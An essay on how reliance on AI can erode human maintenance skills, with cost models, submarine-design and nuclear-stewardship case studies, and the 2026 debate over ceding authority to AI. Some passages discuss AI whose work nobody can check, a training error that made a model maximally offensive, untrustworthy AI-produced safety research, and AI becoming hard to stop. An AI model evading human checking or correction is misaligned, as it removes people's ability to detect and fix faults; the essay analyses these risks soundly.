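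AI already does much of the coding at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In November 2025, CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning* reported that Claude was helping to write 90 per cent of the company's code. A year later, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing said that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. The percentages are almost the same, but the second describes a larger role for Claude, because it counts code Claude wrote rather than code it helped to write. Neither figure shows who decided what to build or how much of the code a person read. AI also depends on hardware, and somebody still has to replace failed chips and connect transformers.

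The premise that AI will maintain itself is therefore close to true of the code at one laboratory, but much less true of the factories and power lines. The natural objection is that people will keep the critical tasks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says the company does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models fully autonomously. Russell adds a reason to keep people in the factories, telling 80,000 Hours that AI could not improve itself without limit unless it, or people acting for it, could build and run chip factories. Relying on people to make chips leaves AI's maintenance vulnerable, but it also limits how far AI can improve itself.

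Competition may weaken this check. Hendrycks and colleagues expect firms that keep people in charge of decisions to fall behind firms that don't, until replacing managers with AI seems inevitable. The people who remain may only monitor the AI, and Bainbridge explained why operators who only monitor a system lose the skills they need to take over from it. A laboratory could therefore employ thousands of engineers and still be unable to build a model without AI.

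Using AI to maintain AI also creates a circular dependence. Anthropic says in its filing that each new Claude directly speeds up the development of the next, so if Claude failed, repairing it would take longer. Electricity grids have a similar problem. Many power stations need outside power to start, so operators keep a few that can start without it. An AI laboratory could keep an older, working model for the same purpose.

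Repairing a language model is also unusual. In 2023 Russell described how developers make one by adjusting about a trillion numbers until it performs well, without knowing how the result works. Researchers have learned more since then, but engineers still correct a model largely by training it further and testing it again. In Naur's terms, no team ever had the full theory of such a program, so the knowledge a laboratory can lose is how to train and test it.

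### Whether AI could become unavailable

Many companies sell AI, and anyone with suitable computers can download some models and run them without the maker's help. This makes a total loss of AI seem very unlikely. Suppose a hospital can switch between five suppliers, each down 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all five will be down at once for about one hour every million years.

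Having five suppliers protects the hospital against a fault at one company, but the suppliers may not fail independently. If all five depend on one electricity grid that is down 0.1 per cent of the time, the hospital will be without AI for almost nine hours a year. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures can spread together when institutions share models or infrastructure.

Governments can also withdraw access. During about five weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government twice intervened to restrict or delay access to leading models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Delaying a new model does less harm than removing one that hospitals already use, but a country that buys its AI abroad has reason for concern. States might also attack each other's AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals will respond to any bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes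 on data centres. They see this threat as a deterrent that could keep the peace. If deterrence failed, ordinary users might lose the data centres they relied on.

Downloadable models protect well against a supplier's bankruptcy or a foreign government's order, but not against a shortage of chips. They are also politically disputed. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argues that wide access to powerful AI guards against control by a few companies and governments. Amodei wants tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help China develop strong downloadable models, though he has not asked for a complete ban.

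But widespread copying makes AI hard to stop as well as hard to lose. A company can withdraw a faulty model from its own data centres, but it cannot delete the copies on a million other computers. The objection therefore weakens the third premise's claim that AI may become unavailable, but strengthens its claim that people may need to stop AI and have trouble doing so.

The people who build AI take that need seriously. The petition with more than 1,200 signatures asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if it begins to move beyond human control. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that laboratory leaders increasingly felt unable to slow down safely on their own. They mostly want to slow the development of new models. Switching off a model already in use is harder because people would lose something they already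 have.

The more a society depends on AI, the more harm shutting it down would do. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to a power grid, which nobody can shut down without immense harm. Grey and Segerie (2025) call this difficulty the Collingridge dilemma in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, too much depends on the technology for them to change it easily.

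### Whether people could recover in time

The fourth premise is that people will take longer to regain a capacity than the systems that depend on it can go without it.

The premise does not require a permanent loss. People have usually recovered technologies they badly needed, which is an objection to the premise, and Grey and Segerie cite work that rates the chance of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers as extremely low. But recovery could still come too late for a hospital or a water supply. A society might recover sooner by settling for a cruder method than the one it lost. It would have manuals, machines to take apart and whatever explanations AI had already written down.

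The reply is that past recoveries often relied on experts from elsewhere. The Barrow shipyard had help from American submarine designers, and Anglo-Saxon England had help from masons and glassmakers from Gaul. If every country relied on AI for the same work, no country would have experts to send.

The number of teachers would then limit how fast a country could rebuild its expertise. Suppose a country has kept 1 per cent of the experts it needs, each can train three newcomers in ten years, and nobody retires. The number of experts quadruples every ten years, so the country has enough after about 33 years. If it had kept 10 per cent, it would need about 17 years. AI could greatly shorten this time by teaching newcomers, provided it still worked.

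W varies even more than R. A city can go ten years without new bridges but cannot go a week without clean water. The premise is almost certainly true of some systems and false of others, so the useful task is to find out which. Whether it is true of a given system also depends on how AI fails.

### A short general outage

Suppose a fault shuts down all the main AI services for three days. Nobody can retrain in that time, so R is irrelevant unless people already have the skill. The argument then depends almost entirely on W, the time each system can wait.

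Imagine that AI checks 2,000 prescriptions a day at a large hospital, and that when it stops working, the remaining pharmacists can check only 200. If 150 prescriptions are urgent, the other patients have to wait, but everyone is safe. If 400 are urgent, the staff must either leave some patients without medicine or hand it out unchecked. The hospital can work out in advance how many prescriptions its pharmacists can check and how many are likely to be urgent. It cannot count on borrowing pharmacists, because neighbouring hospitals will be in the same position. Many organizations can depend on the same AI. In November 2025, 300,000 businesses were already using Claude, according to CBS News.

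An AI outage can cause trouble even if people lost the relevant skills much less than a generation ago. A pharmacist who last checked a prescription without AI two years ago may just be slow. Occasional outages might even help. In the mathematical model by Park and colleagues, periodic AI failures leave people more capable because they have to practise. But a one-day outage each year gives them very little practice, and its main value may be to reveal which tasks nobody can do.

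### A lasting cut in chips, power or suppliers

In a long interruption, people have time to relearn, and the outcome depends on whether anyone can still teach them. The argument therefore depends mostly on its first and fourth premises.

A cut in the supply of new chips would leave the most time to respond. If chips last six years and those in use are of evenly mixed ages, a sixth of today's computing power would disappear each year after deliveries stopped. Essential services would begin to run short after three years if they needed half of today's computing power, or after almost five and a half if they needed only a tenth. A recruit at the American weapons laboratories took five years to become useful, so a society that rationed its chips strictly, kept its teachers and began training at once might just train people in time. It would also have to know which uses were essential, and Britain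 had trouble finding out even who relied on its old telephone lines.

Losing electricity or a foreign supplier would leave much less time. A wide and lasting power failure would be worst, because people would have to repair the grid without the AI that normally helped them. Grid repair is therefore one of the skills it would be most dangerous to leave to AI alone.

### AI that works but that nobody can check

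In another scenario, AI never stops. It designs the bridges, approves the drugs and maintains its own software, but nobody can tell whether it does these things well. This scenario assumes that people may need to correct AI. W hardly matters here, because people never begin to recover if they don't know that anything is wrong.

Grey and Segerie describe an accident at OpenAI in which a programming error swapped a plus and a minus during the training of an early language model. The model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. The offensive text was hard to miss, but a similar error that made an AI slightly overestimate the strength of steel might go unnoticed until a bridge cracked.

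People already depend on surgeons and pilots whose technique they cannot judge, but other surgeons and pilots can judge it, and the public relies on them through examinations, inspections and courts. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, argues that earlier technologies changed how intellectual work was divided but left people responsible for interpreting and checking the results. AI can find, filter and combine information and present a conclusion in one step. If no human expert could check that conclusion, relying on AI would differ from relying on a surgeon or pilot.

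AI systems could check one another, which should help if they have different weaknesses. But CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that Amodei cautions against relying too heavily on AI-generated research on AI safety, because the systems that produce it may not be trustworthy. People can also judge results without understanding the method that produced them. A town can load a bridge with lorries before opening it, and a computer can check a mathematical proof. Judging by results works poorly when they take decades to appear, as with the long-term effects of a drug or the storage of nuclear waste.

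This is probably the most worrying of the four scenarios, because spare chips and extra suppliers would not prevent it. A society would need people or independent tests able to detect bad work, and would have to keep them even when everything seemed to be going well.

### AI that works and teaches well

In the most hopeful case, AI is reliable, people can check it, and it teaches anyone who wants to learn. Teaching shortens R, and reliability makes people less likely to need to recover. The argument then depends on its first premise, particularly Russell's claim that people will stop learning what they do not need.

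Competition between suppliers will probably also favor assistants that give users less practice. Suppose one assistant requires a trainee engineer to attempt each calculation first, and another gives the answer at once. An employer facing a deadline will probably buy the second. Grey and Segerie describe enfeeblement as the sum of many such choices, each sensible by itself. An employer or government that values the skill can still pay for practice, as airlines pay for simulator sessions.

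If advanced AI never became less capable, the practical harm of depending on it would be small. Civilisation would keep running, and most of what people gave up would be work they did not want to do. They might also have lost something more important, but that is a question about how to live rather than about maintaining technology.

### The capacity to care

Russell's *Human Compatible* describes people as passengers on a cruise ship run by machines, and recommends a culture that values autonomy, agency and ability. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, the philosopher Rousse (2026) finds this helpful but thinks it misses the greater danger, that people will lose the capacity to care about the world and so stop being engaged with it.

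Care in this sense is a set of skills rather than a feeling. Rousse describes four of them: being open to things that turn out to matter, putting a vague concern into words, committing oneself without a guarantee of success, and coordinating with others through requests and promises. A drug cartel can have these skills just as a charity can, so having them does not make anyone good. The skills fade without practice, and AI that settles every uncertainty and drafts every message leaves people no occasion to practice them.

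These skills matter for maintenance too. A technician who hears a pump making an odd noise might stop to listen, say what bothers her, persuade her manager to halt the line although she may be wrong, and arrange the repair with two other teams. She would use all four skills, and only the repair itself would need technical knowledge. If AI monitors the pump and books the repair, the plant may run better, but nobody there has a reason to take any of these steps.

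Rousse argues conceptually and cites no measurements of whether people who use AI care less about their work. Rousse's view is also closer to Russell's than it sounds, since Russell called a human race without purpose a disaster in the 80,000 Hours interview and listed it alongside nuclear war and climate change. Rousse is right that people who no longer care will not begin to relearn a lost skill. But caring is not enough to recover one, as families in post-Roman Britain found when their potters had gone.

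### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of three AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should give to AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios had reported that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei believed humanity would give some authority to superintelligent AI, and should do so safely rather than fight to keep control. Anthropic disputed the report, saying that Amodei had consistently supported human oversight and that the company trained Claude to preserve it.

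Amodei rejected as "absurd" the idea that he wanted people to surrender their free will, in a post quoted at length in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He wrote that autocrats have always claimed to decide faster and better than democracies, and that the case against them applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished governing from specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thought AI should often do by itself. In February he had told *The New York Times* that people would really want to turn life-critical cases over to AI.

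Amodei's rivals defended human control without explaining how to keep it. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that offering a cure for cancer in return for all future agency was a terrible sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* that, in the same week, Wang also found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. All three companies sell products that automate work, and Amodei accused competitors of talking about human agency without making their products any different. Anthropic had listed its shares only a week earlier, so it had its own reasons to reassure the public.

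None of the three defended government by AI, so the dispute was narrower than the headlines suggested. Amodei's distinction is a sensible rule about authority, but it does little to preserve maintenance capacity, which people could lose even if they automated only the tasks he is content to automate. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote, predicts that people will lose control through a series of small decisions that each save time or money, and that they will lose the skills they would need to take it back.

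Sienicki and Sienicki offer a better test. They argue that people can delegate work to AI without being disempowered if they keep effective rights to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Democratic government can secure the rights, but a minister who orders a faulty AI off the electricity grid also needs engineers, or a different AI that somebody can check, ready to run the grid.

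## Ways to keep capacity alive and what they cost

Engineers who could run an electricity grid without AI would need wages and practice every year, even while the AI worked. A government could instead save the money and rebuild the skill if the need arose. The better choice depends on how likely that is, what rebuilding would cost, and how much harm the delay would do.

### The keep-or-rebuild calculation

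Let k be the yearly cost of keeping a capability and p the chance of needing it in any one year. If nobody has kept it, rebuilding costs B and takes d years, and each year of waiting costs L. Keeping it is cheaper on average if

k < p × (B + d × L)

Suppose a water company employs a small team that can make parts for its old pumps. The team costs £1 million a year, and there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the company will need it. Rebuilding a lost team would cost £20 million and take three years.

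| How the city would get water while it waited | Cost of each year's delay | Average yearly cost of having no team |
|---|---|---|
| From a neighbouring company | £5 million | £0.7 million |
| By tanker | £50 million | £3.4 million |
| It could not get enough | No acceptable figure | The formula gives no answer |

If the neighbour can supply water, the company should let the team go, though the expected saving is small. If the yearly chance of failure were 3 per cent instead of 2, keeping the team would be slightly cheaper, and nobody can estimate the chance of a rare failure that precisely. If the city would need tankers, keeping the team is clearly worth the wages.

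If a delay would leave the city without enough water, no saving would make up for it, so the company should first work out how long the city can wait. If the reservoirs hold three days' supply, the company needs the cheapest arrangement that can restore the supply within three days. That might be the team with a stock of finished parts, or a permanent pipe to the next city, which would protect the water supply but let the old skill disappear.

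The formula assumes that a team on the payroll can still do the job. If there is only a 60 per cent chance that it can, the team's value in the tanker case falls from £3.4 million a year to about £2 million. A company that keeps such a team should therefore also pay to test whether it can still do the work.

### Paying submarine designers through a gap

In 2005, the US Navy was about to have no new submarine design under way for the first time since it adopted nuclear power. It asked RAND, which had just studied the design gap before Britain's Astute submarine, to compare letting the designers go with paying some of them to stay.

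RAND simulated the two shipyards that design American nuclear submarines, assuming that one of them did the entire next design. The work would start in 2014, last 15 years and take about 35 million hours.

| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest number of designers and engineers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of keeping them through the gap | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Total cost, including the new design | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
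| Total cost if the yard keeps only those it has work for | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Delay if the yard keeps only those it has work for | About 3 years | About 7 years |

Keeping more than about 1,400 people at Electric Boat would cost more than letting the extra staff go and rebuilding the workforce later.

RAND assumed that the Navy would want a new submarine, but we can work out from its figures how likely a new design must be for retention to save money on average. At Electric Boat, spending $0.6 billion on retention would cut the cost of the design itself from $3.9 billion to $2.9 billion, so the chance of a new design would have to be above about 60 per cent. At Newport News, spending $0.9 billion would save $3 billion, so the threshold would be 30 per cent. Both thresholds would be lower if the Navy also counted the value of getting its submarine three or seven years sooner.

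The table contains projections rather than results. The shipyards, which would have received the money, supplied the figures for hiring, training and productivity. RAND compared these figures with those of other yards but warned against reading much into small differences. That warning applies to the 10 per cent saving at Electric Boat.

Retained designers also need work that maintains their skills. Both yards believed that designers who spend more than a year supporting existing submarines begin to lose their proficiency at designing new ones. RAND considered having them work on updates to the current class, joint projects with allies, or designs that nobody would build. It doubted that even a combination of these would preserve their skills as well as a real new design.

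It therefore advised the Navy to consider starting the next design in 2009 and spreading it over 20 years. It estimated that this would cut costs by a further 17 per cent at Electric Boat and 22 per cent at Newport News, because the designers would be doing useful work instead of waiting for it. The risks were higher overheads and a submarine that was out of date by the time it went to sea. Stretching the work would do little for most suppliers. Of the 32 that said they did significant submarine design work, eight showed more than one sign of risk, such as an ageing workforce or having no competitor that could replace them.

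If the Navy rejected the longer schedule, it would also have to protect its own experts. *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007), a summary of the study, estimates that this would cost $30 million to $35 million a year at the Carderock centre, which works on hulls and machinery. The Navy's centre for submarine weapons and combat systems did not need such funding, because modernising the existing fleet already kept its staff in practice.

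A later budget can open a new gap in design work even after careful scheduling has filled an earlier one, and the Navy now faces such a gap. Its budget for fiscal year 2025 postponed the first of its next attack submarines from 2035 to 2040 for lack of money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Next-Generation Attack Submarine (SSN[X]) Program* (2025). In its shipbuilding plan, the Navy admits that the longer wait after the current missile submarine is "a significant challenge" for the design workforce, and adds only that it will manage the challenge.

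### Practice without nuclear tests

Since 1992, the two American laboratories that design nuclear explosives have tried to preserve their design skills without test explosions, the most important form of practice, and without formal design competitions. During the Cold War they carried out over 1,000 test explosions and more than 50 competitions, according to Ambrose (2016), in *Physicists Present Divergent Views on Need for Nuclear Weapon Design Competitions*.

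In 1995 the government replaced testing with a programme called stockpile stewardship. Staff take ageing warheads apart, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and check computer models against the records of old tests. Each year they advise the government on whether the warheads would still work. Ambrose calls the programme a great success because it has let officials certify the weapons with confidence, though the earlier moratorium showed that laboratories can be wrong even when they are confident.

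Judging an old weapon is a different job from designing a new one. A physicist at Los Alamos told the anthropologist McNamara (2002), in *Representing Time*, "We're not designers anymore," and described the group as assessors. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) similarly found that nobody had thoroughly exercised the full set of design skills for over 20 years, because refurbishing a warhead mostly means rebuilding the original design. It also found that the new experimental facilities give designers useful feedback but exercise only some of those skills. The National Academies expected the share of scientists and engineers with hands-on experience of designing or testing a weapon to reach zero in about a decade, which is roughly now.

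It is hard to tell whether the new designers have sound judgement. A senior designer told McNamara that nuclear tests used to show who was good at the job, and asked who would certify the next generation of experts. The National Academies committee found that the laboratories reviewed one another's work well. It looked for problems that reviewers had missed and found no clear example. This is mildly reassuring, but without test explosions a mistake shared by designers and reviewers could go unnoticed for decades. The evidence suggests that the laboratories do careful work and have learned a good deal about ageing, including how plutonium changes, but it does not show that a newcomer could design a reliable new weapon.

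A laboratory could use the archive of old tests to partly check newcomers' skill. It could give them the design of a device from the 1970s without the test result and ask them to predict it. The check would work best with tests that nobody had used to adjust the computer models.

The committee wanted the laboratories to go further and compete to design, build and test prototypes, without a nuclear explosion and on the understanding that the weapons would never enter service. Jill Dahlburg, who co-chaired it, told Congress that if you do not compare your work with experiments, you "can delude yourself very easily". Richard Garwin, one of the designers of the first hydrogen bomb, agreed that competitions could refresh skills but thought the proposal too vague for anyone to judge its costs and benefits. He also suggested that designers could practise through the laboratories' work against nuclear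 terrorism. Other critics feared that foreign governments would see the prototypes as a threat, a problem that water companies and hospitals do not face when their staff practise.

Congress had by then ordered a programme to exercise every stage of weapons work. One of the programme's aims under the U.S. Code is to transfer "direct experience" to the next generation of designers. The order does not seem to have solved the problem. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which favours new warheads, wrote that critical skills had atrophied and that designers relied too heavily on simulation. In 2026 the NNSA told senators that it would no longer be solely a stewardship organisation and would concentrate on production.

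The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* reports that the administration has proposed $499 million for fiscal year 2027 for a programme to design and prototype new systems and speed up their delivery. That is less than 2 per cent of the $27.44 billion requested for all nuclear weapons activities (Congressional Research Service, *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*, 2026). Both sums would pay for more than practice, so neither is the cost of preserving designers' judgement.

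### Rebuilding on a schedule

The arms race used to preserve nuclear weapons skills as a by-product. McNamara writes that the United States retired most warheads after 15 to 20 years and replaced them with new designs, so the laboratories always had a weapon for novices to learn on. When the replacements stopped, both the weapons and the workforce that understood them began to age.

The Ise shrine in Japan has a similar cycle for religious reasons. Every twenty years, carpenters build new copies of its main wooden halls on the neighbouring plot and then take down the old ones. They first did this in 690 and most recently in 2013. The interval is short enough for a carpenter to help at 25, lead the work at 45 and advise at 65. With a fifty-year interval, hardly anyone would work on two rebuildings. The shrine has also been growing its own cypress trees for future halls since the 1920s.

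In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, civil wars stopped the rebuilding of the main halls for more than 120 years. Carpenters later resumed it, although nobody who had worked on the previous halls was still alive. They could draw on records and on the skills of people who built other shrines and temples. The regular rebuilding has therefore been useful but not indispensable, and steady work on other shrines and temples may have mattered as much.

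Few owners can afford to replace something that still works just to keep builders in practice. A new Virginia-class attack submarine, for example, costs more than $4 billion. But owners can often spread out replacements they will need anyway. A city with 40 bridges that each last 80 years can keep a crew permanently in work by replacing one every two years. If it replaces all 40 in one decade, the crew will have nothing to build for the next 70 years.

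### Storing records and tools

Recording an expert is much cheaper than employing a successor. Los Alamos films its specialists, and companies can now have AI interview an engineer, transcribe the answers and look for gaps in them. Examples of such recording are much easier to find than measurements of its results. The number of hours recorded does not measure whether a newcomer can do the work afterwards.

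Before its expert retires, a firm could test how much the recordings help trainees. It could give the same ten faults to two groups of trainees, let only one group use the recordings, and compare how many faults each group fixed and how long it took. If the trainees with recordings could not fix four of the faults, the expert could use the remaining months to teach those repairs in person.

Even weak recordings may be worth making. The water company's 2 per cent yearly risk means about a one in three chance of needing the pump skills within twenty years. If £50,000 of interviews cut the £20 million cost of rebuilding by only 5 per cent, the average saving would be about £330,000. But managers may treat the recordings as a reason to let the team go. Dahlburg compared building a nuclear weapon to cooking, in which a recipe and a video do not fully replace time in the kitchen.

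Owners can also store tools. The US Navy plans to keep the tooling for its Super Hornet fighter after the last deliveries in late 2027, so that it could restart production. According to Shephard's *US Navy keeps Super Hornet production restart option open*, nobody has assessed what a restart would cost. Without that figure, the Navy cannot tell whether the tools are worth storing. Storing them also will not preserve the workers' skills or keep the suppliers available.

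### Proposals for work that AI does

In November 2026 the US Navy invited companies to propose ways of using what it calls "Super Intelligence" to help design its next attack submarine, according to Shephard's *US Navy opens SSN(X) design competition*. AI could help a depleted workforce through the coming gap, but it could also take over the tasks young designers would have learned from, unless the Navy decides in advance which of those tasks people should still do.

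**Reserved practice.** One proposal is to make people do a fixed share of their work without AI. Park and colleagues simulated this rule with an AI rated 0.9 on a scale where 1 is full human skill.

| Share of tasks that people must do without AI | Average skill they keep |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

The paper emphasises that a 20 per cent rule preserves 92 per cent more skill than no rule, but people would still have less than a third of full skill, which might not be enough to care for patients well during an outage. It also estimates that each day without AI would lose about a fifth of that day's output, which seems too low for its own model. If output depends on ability, workers at 0.31 of full skill would produce about a third of what the AI does, and one such day a week would reduce the week's output by about 13 per cent.

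There is little real-world evidence on whether regular practice without automation preserves skill. The American aviation regulator advises airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when they are not busy, but Park and colleagues cite no measurement of the effect. The colonoscopy centre that put AI in only half its rooms came closer to a trial. Its doctors kept practising without AI, and their unaided results did not fall. But the centre had no comparison group of doctors who always used AI, so we cannot tell whether working in the rooms without AI preserved the skill.

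**Planned work without AI.** If the simulation is right, a monthly drill would be useful mainly for exposing problems, because it would do much less than regular practice to maintain skill. Average skill in the simulation is 0.13 with perfectly reliable AI, 0.16 if the AI fails 5 per cent of the time (about one working day a month), and 0.35 if it fails a quarter of the time. A hospital that hid its AI's advice from the pharmacists for a morning might discover that only two of them remembered the dose limits for newborn babies. The AI could keep checking in the background and interrupt if a patient was in danger.

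**Training posts.** An employer or government could pay for junior jobs that AI has made unprofitable. Suppose a country wants a permanent reserve of 300 experts, each of whom trains for ten years and then works for thirty. It needs ten new experts a year, and so 100 trainees at any time. If each trainee costs £40,000 a year more than their work is worth, the reserve needs a subsidy of £4 million a year, on top of the cost of employing the experts.

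Many governments already subsidise training posts for doctors. The case for using such subsidies to protect skills from AI rests on models such as Ide's and on experiments in which people who let AI do their exercises learned less. The posts would fail if trainees merely passed on the AI's answers. Funders should therefore tie payment to what trainees can do unaided at the end, just as student pilots must show their skill in a test flight.

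**Tested fallback procedures.** A fallback is a plan for providing a service another way, whether with people, simpler software or a different AI. Airlines and power companies have long kept backups for ordinary equipment failures. They have had little chance to test them against the loss of AI that does most of the skilled work, because few organisations depend on AI that heavily yet.

A test is not much use unless it is realistic. If a hospital announces the test a month ahead and brings in extra pharmacists, it will only learn how well it copes with a failure it has prepared for. It should also check that its backup does not run in the same data centre as the main system.

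### The case for letting go

Most lost capabilities are never needed again. Suppose a government keeps 100 old skills alive for twenty years at £1 million a year each, for a total of £2 billion. If only two of them are ever needed, and rebuilding each would have cost £200 million including the cost of delay, letting all 100 lapse would have cost £400 million. Keeping only the ten that seemed most important would have cost £200 million, and would have been the best of the three options if those ten included the two that were needed.

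Choosing which skills to preserve is difficult because the experts who know a skill best also have jobs to protect. A government can reasonably ask them what would fail without the skill, how soon, and who else could do the work. It may need people who can check a result rather than produce one. For some software, a machine-checked proof can do part of the checking.

The money spent on preserving a skill could also go towards replacing the equipment that requires it. If modern pumps that any engineering firm could repair cost £10 million, the same as ten years of the old team's wages, buying them would be a better use of the money than preserving the skill. But the company would still need the old team until all the new pumps were working, and should pay them enough to stay until then.
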